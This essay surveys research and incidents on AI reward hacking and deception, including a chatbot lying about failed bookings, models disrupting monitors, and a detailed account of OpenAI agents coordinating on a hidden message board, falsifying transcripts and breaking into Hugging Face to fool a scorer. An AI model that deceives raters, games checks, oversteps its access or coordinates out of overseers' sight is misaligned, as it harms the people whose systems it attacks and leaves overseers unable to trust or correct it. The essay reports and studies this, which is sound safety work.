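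A probe that checks a model's internal activity for signs of deception did little better than guessing on the models that had learned to mislead through ordinary RLHF. A similar probe had almost perfectly detected flawed code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it.

### Singling out the users who can be manipulated

A chatbot's users usually tell it far more about themselves than raters do. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained chatbot, and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from users simulated by other language models.

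In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give a thumbs-down if the chatbot mentioned it. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, people talked to the chatbot as they might to a therapist, and some rewarded it for encouraging drug use or violence. It learned to do so within a few rounds of training.

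The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the therapy setting vulnerable in this way. The chatbot learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and gave harmful encouragement only to them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. This earns more reward than treating all users the same, because the other 98% would have marked the chatbot down for harmful advice. An auditor who read 20 conversations at random would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing no vulnerable users. The chatbot scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

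Attempts to fix this had mixed results. Safety examples did little to reduce the harm even when they made up 75% of the training data, though they improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests. Using a second model to veto harmful conversations before training worked better. In the booking task, this stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Cotra and Christiano both worried that penalties would select for manipulation that people find harder to notice, and this is a small real example. The chatbot didn't need any foresight to do this, because the veto removed one rewarded behaviour from the training data and left another.

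The researchers led the chatbot to these opportunities by building settings in which harmful behaviour earned the most approval. They call one of the settings unrealistic, and the experiments involved no real users. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update, released a few months later, provides some of the missing evidence, since feedback from real users contributed to a milder version of the problem.

It also matters which users had a false belief. Those with imaginary tickets were deceived, but someone who wants encouragement to take drugs, and gets it, may be rating the conversation sincerely. Much of what the chatbot learned was dangerously extreme flattery. When the researchers let it reason privately before answering, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, though such reasoning may not reflect what drives a model's behaviour.

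The experiment is limited as evidence about takeover because its conversations were short. Williams and colleagues tried rewarding the chatbot over as many as ten steps, but training became unstable and the chatbot did no more harm than before. They suspect their training method was too weak for longer plans.

### From flattery to the scoring code

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues trained a model on flattery and small cheats, then tested whether it would rewrite the code that computed its reward. This is the closest of the early experiments to Cotra's story because it directly tests the connection between deceiving the rater and tampering with the reward.

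The model sometimes tampered, but Williams and colleagues describe such cases as very rare and the series of training tasks as carefully crafted. Wen and colleagues object that the experimenters designed the rewards to be hacked and gave the model hidden space to reason, so the result may not carry over to ordinary training. The experiment supports the claim that a model can go from flattery to tampering, but it gives little reason to expect that most models will. The experimenters could always restore the file, so the tampering wasn't a seizure of the reward channel.

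*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* found a similar progression using a more direct method. The researchers trained a model to copy examples of reward hacking that did little harm. In tests, it went on to hack rewards in ways that required causing serious harm and evading oversight. Here too the researchers taught the model the first step, which it learned by copying examples rather than by discovering that cheating earns reward.

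By 2025, models were tampering with scoring code without any such preparation. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, describes how leading models behaved on software and AI research tasks. METR had already tried the tasks on people and AI agents to make the instructions clear and cheating difficult. Several models still changed the tests or the scoring code to raise their scores, often successfully.

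These models tampered spontaneously, but nothing suggests that they tried to persuade a rater first. An automatic scorer graded their work, so there was often no rater to persuade. For an agent that already edits files, the scoring code may be no harder to edit than any other file. Cotra's order, with soft manipulation first and tampering later, depends on tampering being harder, and in programming it often isn't.

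### Cheating in production training

In November 2025 Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid and colleagues. The researchers told models about some ways to cheat on coding tasks, either in the prompt or through invented documents. They then trained the models on tasks where the cheating worked, taken from those Anthropic uses to train its real models. Models that learned to cheat also misbehaved in tests unrelated to coding.

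Outsiders couldn't check this on Anthropic's models, so in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment with openly available models. They used two sizes of Olmo, from an open research project, and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS. In one version, the prompt described the cheats and asked the model not to use them. In the other, the model was trained on about 70,000 invented articles, papers and blog posts about the cheats, and the prompt didn't mention them.

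All four models learned to cheat under most settings when the prompt described how, despite being asked not to. With the documents alone, the two Olmo models learned to cheat but the two GPT-OSS models didn't. The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. One run of the smaller Olmo model framed a colleague 65% of the time in one test, but disrupted a monitor only 4% of the time in another. Averaged over all the tests, the Olmo models trained on documents misbehaved in about 6% to 13% of cases.

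Some of that may have causes other than learning to cheat. The smaller Olmo model drifted slightly towards misbehaviour even when the researchers gave it the same training with the cheats disabled. In two of the four models, reading the documents raised the rate of misbehaviour before any reinforcement learning, which Anthropic hadn't seen in its own model. When the researchers accidentally combined the documents with the prompt, the largest model misbehaved less than before.

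In both experiments, models first attack automatic checks, which belong to the sensors and reports in the reward channel. The researchers pointed the models to the opportunity. The models then misbehaved in other ways that nobody had rewarded. This supports part of the takeover argument, because it shows that learning to cheat on code can affect how a model treats colleagues and monitors. Of these behaviours, disrupting a monitor is the closest to seizing the channel. Across the runs with either prompts or documents for which Golechha and colleagues give detailed results, models disrupted the monitor between 1% and 18% of the time, usually less often than they framed the colleague. Nothing indicates that they did it because deception had stopped earning reward.

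### How reward-seeking emerges

A model can hack its reward without wanting reward. In some of Golechha and colleagues' runs, a model worked on an honest solution in its written reasoning but then cheated. This happened more often when the penalty for drifting from the starting model was stronger. The researchers suggest the cheating might have become something like a memorised habit, which would also explain why it spread less. Turner's account of reinforcement learning fits such cases well.

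The harder thing to explain is why a model would start reasoning about reward in general. A simple mathematical model of training offers one answer. Let p be the chance that the AI reasons about reward on a given attempt. Let R be the reward it can expect when it does, and L the reward it can expect when it relies on skills specific to the task:

expected reward = p × R + (1 − p) × L

If training nudges the AI in whatever direction raises expected reward, the push towards reasoning about reward is:

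p × (1 − p) × (R − L)

Suppose the AI reasons about reward once in a thousand attempts, and doing so raises its expected reward from 0.4 to 0.6. The push toward reasoning about reward is then about 0.0002. The push on the task-specific skill, (1 − p) × L × (1 − L), is about 0.24, over a thousand times stronger. The skill will probably improve until reasoning about reward no longer helps, and the AI will never become a reward-seeker.

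If the model trains on a thousand different tasks, and what it learns about reward on one task carries over fully to all the others, the pushes toward reward-seeking add up to about 0.2. That is almost as strong as the push of 0.24 that each task-specific skill gets, assuming those skills don't carry over at all. The rarer reward-seeking reasoning is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before the push toward it exceeds the push toward each task-specific skill.

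This offers a possible mechanism behind Cotra's emphasis on diverse tasks, but it conveniently assumes that each attempt either involves reasoning about reward or doesn't, and that the two kinds of skill never help each other. One reader pointed out that arithmetic also carries over to many tasks and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Training could favour broad honest skills for the same reason.

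Højmark and colleagues found that o3's beliefs about the grader affected its behaviour more as training went on, and OpenAI found that o3 also reasoned more about tests and graders. Both findings are consistent with o3 coming to care more about what earns reward. Neither study varied the number of training tasks, so neither tests whether task variety caused these changes. A direct test would be to train small models on different numbers of tasks and measure how well each kind of skill carries over.

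Writing for Redwood Research in May 2026, Mallen judged that models' attempts to score well were still somewhat incoherent but increasingly resembled fitness-seeking. That seems fair, though it leaves open whether the models pursue reward for its own sake, and chasing scores still falls far short of a plan to control the scores.

### Incidents outside designed experiments

Evidence of how models behave when nobody is trying to make them misbehave has grown quickly. By mid-2026, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Of these, 18 came from METR's own tests of models' abilities, 24 from public documents (mostly Anthropic's reports on its models), and two from companies that shared them anonymously. METR left out tests meant to provoke misbehaviour.

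METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) grades each incident on overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and on deception. Deception includes lying to users, erasing evidence and choosing an approach that is less likely to get caught. Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection.

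Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* describes an agent that accidentally saw the right answer to a problem, then widened the margin of error on its estimate so the result wouldn't look suspiciously exact. Its internal activity included patterns that researchers associate with manipulation and avoiding suspicion. This is a better example of deliberate rater manipulation than anything in the 2024 studies, because the agent seems to have considered what a reader would find believable.

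None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents. None of the incidents was a seizure of the reward channel, by the test of whether people can still find and correct the error. A few were nearly as severe as what an agent would have to do to start running copies of itself without permission. METR thinks the agents were far from able to keep such copies running against a determined effort to shut them down.

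The collection shows that deception and overreach often occur together. It can't show that one leads to the other, since each entry is a single episode and an agent may lie to cover up what it has already done, which would reverse Cotra's order. METR also chose the most interesting cases from its own tests, where it had found over 100 cheating solutions, and a language model did the grading. The numbers aren't a fair comparison between companies either, because those that publish more will appear more often.

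OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents involving their AI models by September 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents*, which cites reporting by Axios that month. Most had caused no known harm outside the companies. The most prominent was the July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the company to steal test answers.

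The UK AI Security Institute systematically looked for cheating in its own cybersecurity tests. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tried to cheat at least some of the time, although no prompt asked for it. More capable models didn't cheat consistently more or less than weaker ones. When the institute asked models afterwards what they had done, they didn't reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some of this may have been honest misunderstanding of the rules.

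One of these tests was impossible to solve because of a mistake in its setup. The model kept looking for a way to cheat, then used an outside service to try to break into the institute's testing systems, which set off a security alarm. UK AISI says the attempt could have worked against weaker security. This is the most suggestive case of escalation among the institute's results, since the model moved from the task itself to the systems used to test it. But it escalated because honest work couldn't succeed, whereas the AI in the takeover stories attacks even though its raters are already pleased with it.

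Outsiders would need much more access than they normally have to explain such cases. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to rerun the models involved to find out whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. Researchers could also remove parts of the training data to see which produced the behaviour. That would come much closer than collecting more incidents to testing whether rewarded deception leads to tampering.

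### Cheating rates in late 2026

On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker that includes a test of reward hacking. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports rates from 0.8% to 62.8% across 25 scenarios. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety had published its own test, CheatBench, in October. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives considerably higher rates for CheatBench.

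| Model | Gray Swan's test | CheatBench |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | No figure reported |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | No figure reported |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 11% |
| Meta Muse Spark 1.3 | No figure reported | 39% |
| xAI Grok | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) | 78% (version not given) |
| Google Gemini | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 75% (version not given) |

In both tests, cheating varied enormously between AI developers' models, which supports the UK institute's view that training methods matter more than ability alone. The tests produced different cheating rates for the same model, so a rate means little without knowing which test it came from. Mantas Mazeika, one of CheatBench's developers, told IT Brew that simply telling a model to do its own work can sometimes reduce cheating.

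A single reward-hacking rate also doesn't show which part of the reward channel the model attacked. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gives models shortcuts that range from skipping a check to tampering with functions that affect the evaluation. Skipping a check produces a misleading report, while tampering interferes with the scoring itself. A model that often skipped checks but never tampered would be much less worrying than one that tampered just as often but never skipped checks. All these tests deliberately give the model an opportunity to cheat, and none offers lasting control of the reward.

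Gray Swan argues that the cheating rate should be very close to zero because agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. If an agent had an independent 0.8% chance of cheating at each of 100 opportunities, the probability that it would cheat at least once would be about 55%. At 4.1%, the probability would be about 98%.

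The low rates of the newest models could mean that developers have trained them to be more honest. But Mazeika warns that training may also inadvertently teach models to evade monitors. A benchmark counts only the cheating that its graders detect, so it can't distinguish a model that has stopped cheating from one that has learned to hide it. Honest tests, which offer a model real control over its reward, might expose some of the models that these benchmarks miss.

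## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that they did this mainly to learn how to get their answers past the scorer. The break-in first looked like an attempt to steal the test's answers, but the investigation found that the agents had worked out how to produce them days earlier.

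Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They published their findings on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own account. Cotra had predicted in 2022 that an AI like Alex would deceive its raters before seizing control, and during the visit she could examine how far real agents had gone.

### How the agents came to work together

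The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known security flaw. The agent has to use the flaw to get a hidden piece of data, called a flag, and submit it as proof. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are unintentionally impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

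From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access. About 95% of the agents that later joined the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do.

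All the agents could install software from the same internal store, and some realised that they could leave messages there. Agents had already done this during training in May and June, and one OpenAI team had noticed some of it. When OpenAI rebuilt the store in early July, it wiped the old messages, but the people leading the response hadn't understood why they mattered. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a new message asking for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using the store as a message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

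### Cheating a scorer that did not exist

Within hours, the agents found a general way to work out the flag for any task without using the flaw. They would have passed if they had submitted those flags, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how a flag was obtained. But some had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a model would also read each agent's transcript, the record of what it had done, and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way.

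The agents therefore spent days trying to deceive a rater that didn't exist. They called an agent "poisoned" once the flag had appeared in its transcript, because they expected the scorer to detect it. Every agent with an impossible task needed a way to make cheating look like honest work, and the poisoned ones also needed to remove evidence.

One poisoned agent with a large budget for its task began to organise the others. While it was active, it gave out roughly a tenth of the assignments on the board, and other agents passed on parts of their assignments. The teams tried to substitute easier programs for the ones they were supposed to attack, to falsify their transcripts, and to interfere with the scoring.

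On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face login credentials left exposed on the internet. The next day agents gained access to the company's servers, and hundreds dropped other projects to join. About 700 took part. An AI classifier examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and judged that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. Many had only a vague hope of finding something useful.

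Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators of the attack. The investigators don't know why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, agents also gained administrator access to one of the company's own research clusters on 19 July, partly by using material that earlier agents had left in the software store. A security alert that day started the investigation, and on 20 July OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on Hugging Face.

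### Deception, control and correction

The agents interfered with several links of the reward channel, but their biggest successes were on systems that had nothing to do with scoring.

| What the agents did | What they hoped to gain | How far they got |
|---|---|---|
| Falsified new entries in their transcripts | A cheat that looked like honest work | Small tests succeeded in at least 96 transcripts |
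| Tried to erase old entries | No evidence that they had seen the flag | No known success by 13 July |
| Put easier programs in the software store | A task that they could solve as instructed | OpenAI found no sign that any test used them |
| Left programs running after submitting their work | Information about the scorer | They learned part of the command that started it |
| Broke into Hugging Face | Information about the scorer, or solutions | Wide access, but no known way to fool the scorer |

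The first two rows are attempts at rater manipulation. The easier programs are a borderline case, since they would have changed the task, but they would still have misled the scorer about what the agent had achieved. The break-in was a real seizure of somebody else's computers, but it didn't give the agents control of their scores, and most of them wanted it to help them deceive the scorer. In the takeover stories, AIs turn to force when deception is no longer enough, whereas these agents used an attack to support a deception.

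Neither account describes an attempt to stop humans from ever correcting the scores. OpenAI could have thrown out any result it distrusted. Within hours of tracing the activity on 20 July, its staff had removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled the parts of the store that carried messages. When Hugging Face revoked the stolen credentials, some agents waited for access to return or reported the loss to the board. People could still find the error and lower the reward, so by that test the incident wasn't a seizure of the reward channel.

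Successful erasure would still have made correction harder. In every case Wijk and colleagues saw, agents said they were interested in falsifying transcripts as a way to fool the automated scorer. But human investigators rely on the same transcripts, so a method that fooled the scorer could have fooled them too.

The two accounts differ on how much of the falsification worked. OpenAI's technical report states that none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders or monitors use. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts OpenAI gave them, and all of these entries were obvious, small-scale tests. The statements could both be true if OpenAI's monitors use records other than those transcripts, but neither account explains the discrepancy. The access that agents gained on 19 July is harder to assess because the outside investigators examined events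 only up to 13 July. OpenAI mentions no attempt to use that access to change or protect a score.

OpenAI was using the ExploitGym scores to measure ability, not as training rewards, so passing wouldn't have led directly to a weight update. The agents pursued a high score anyway. This fits an AI that wants good ratings whether or not anyone is training on them, but it also fits one repeating what it learned in training.

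### What the agents wrote about their reasons

Agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some asked themselves whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were already attacking. OpenAI quotes a few agents that refused to take part, and one agent vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this manipulation. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

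The agents also worked for more than their own scores. Some experiments were likely to ruin the run of the agent that tried them, but the results might help all the others. Recruiters looked for agents that were poisoned or had little budget left, and sometimes pressured them. An agent that still had a very large budget hesitated to end its run early, then concluded: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another promised to run an experiment, then tried to delay it until a third told it that the results could save hundreds of others. Several agents crashed or ended their own runs in these experiments.

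Many volunteers believed they would fail anyway, so they weren't giving up much. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of passing, and an experiment would end its run but raise the chances of 500 others by 0.2 percentage points each. The agent gives up 0.02 expected passes, and the others gain one in total. The experiment is therefore worthwhile to the agent if it cares about each of the others at least 2% as much as it cares about itself.

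Even so, an agent that wanted only its own reward would have no reason to volunteer. Agents also shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks and rarely asked for anything in return. They showed no sign of leaving the work to others, the free-rider problem that might keep selfish copies from cooperating. But the agent that came up with the idea of reporting on the scorer after submission still acted in its own interest. It removed its own program minutes before it submitted, because it judged the risk to its score too great.

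Concern for others may not be the whole explanation. OpenAI had trained the research model to work with other agents, and believes the unauthorised messages resulted from this training. Agents may have treated requests on the board as instructions. In one case, an agent had decided it shouldn't run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but changed its mind when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Whether copies help one another out of concern or obedience might not matter much for a takeover, but it would matter to developers, who could teach an obedient agent to ignore strangers.

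### How far to trust the transcripts

The agents' written reasoning seems unusually frank. They discussed cheating openly, and the investigators found no case of an agent planning to disguise its reasoning to fool the scorer. The agents apparently didn't expect the scorer to read their reasoning. This may be because OpenAI tries not to train on models' reasoning. But even frank reasoning may not reflect what drives an agent's behaviour.

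The investigators also couldn't read most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts themselves. Many were millions of words or word fragments long, so the investigators used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise them. The same model had powered some of the attackers. It made mistakes that the investigators didn't catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. For example, its summary of one episode didn't make clear that an agent had been malicious and deceptive when it used stolen credentials to submit harmful code under an innocent description. As the technology newsletter Platformer reported, the investigators couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them.

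One commentator suggested that the attackers' transcripts might have misled GPT-5.6 Sol by design, because agents had been trying to write transcripts that would persuade a similar model. Nobody has shown that this happened, and the model's tendency to side with the author of a long document could have a simpler cause.

The investigators missed the falsified entries in an early search for deception and found them only on a later visit. This is a reason for caution about their finding that agents rarely thought about deceiving humans, since subtler falsification would have been even harder to detect. They estimate that their data covered a little over 90% of the activity on the message board between 7 and 13 July, so it may omit rare but important exceptions.

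OpenAI could remove confidential information from the investigators' report and limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so they paraphrased the rest. They say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They also acknowledge being aware, while writing, that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future.

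### Cotra's assessment and the replies

In an essay published that week, Cotra wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the reward hacks known six months earlier. Newsletters including Import AI (2026) quoted this. The takeover she had in mind begins with AIs taking over the company that built them.

In a typical earlier hack, one agent changed a test or opened an answer file. In July, over a thousand agents worked together on projects that outlasted individual runs, looking for general ways to undermine the scoring and hide the evidence. Cotra thinks another jump of this size could lead agents to keep a group of copies running secretly inside an AI company. She expected leading models to be capable of this within six months. The group could then recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect it, while the company handed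 more of its work to AIs. Governments and armed forces might eventually depend on the same AIs.

The July agents weren't trying hard to hide from people. Cotra thinks they could easily have hidden if they had been worried about human investigators instead of a scorer, so a later group might leave less evidence. In an interview, *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, she said the incident might be the clearest warning shot we ever get.

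One reader replied that most of the ways AIs could overpower humanity, such as a sudden robot coup, wouldn't exist within six months. Another pointed out, more accurately, that Cotra's six months seemed to apply only to the secret copies, with a takeover following later. Her estimate also mostly concerns what agents are inclined to do. Halfway along that scale, the agents had still shown no inclination to keep control after the test, and most of her route to takeover depends on people continuing to hand work to AIs they can't check.

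OpenAI calls the incident a warning shot too, but its technical report attributes the behaviour to an "outlier scenario" in which impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents coincided. Agents that did more reasoning were more likely to find and use the message board. In a later experiment, models given ChatGPT's usual instructions and software were over 100 times less likely to compromise systems. OpenAI also reports that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

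The impossible tasks explain why so many agents started looking for another way to pass. But the behaviour isn't just an artefact of the test, since agents often meet broken tasks elsewhere. For example, the first message in May came from an agent that was missing a file during training. OpenAI also found that complex cheating and unauthorised data sharing both increased during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had rewarded some of this behaviour.

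Another of Cotra's readers thought that the agents might just have been trying very hard to finish their tasks. That accounts for their persistence, but the instructions told them to use a particular flaw, and many knew that this was impossible. Instead of reporting the problem, these agents tried to make it look as if they had used the flaw, which suggests that they wanted to pass more than to do the task. Some researchers similarly concluded that the agents were probably seeking scores and weren't schemers, but still considered them far too untrustworthy to carry out AI research on their own. Seeking scores doesn't explain the agents that gave up their runs, unless they had also come to care about other agents' scores.

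Researchers could learn more by running the same model on tasks it can solve honestly, or by giving it a chance to set its score permanently. Wijk and colleagues couldn't try either, because OpenAI had deactivated the model after the incident and denied access even to its own researchers.
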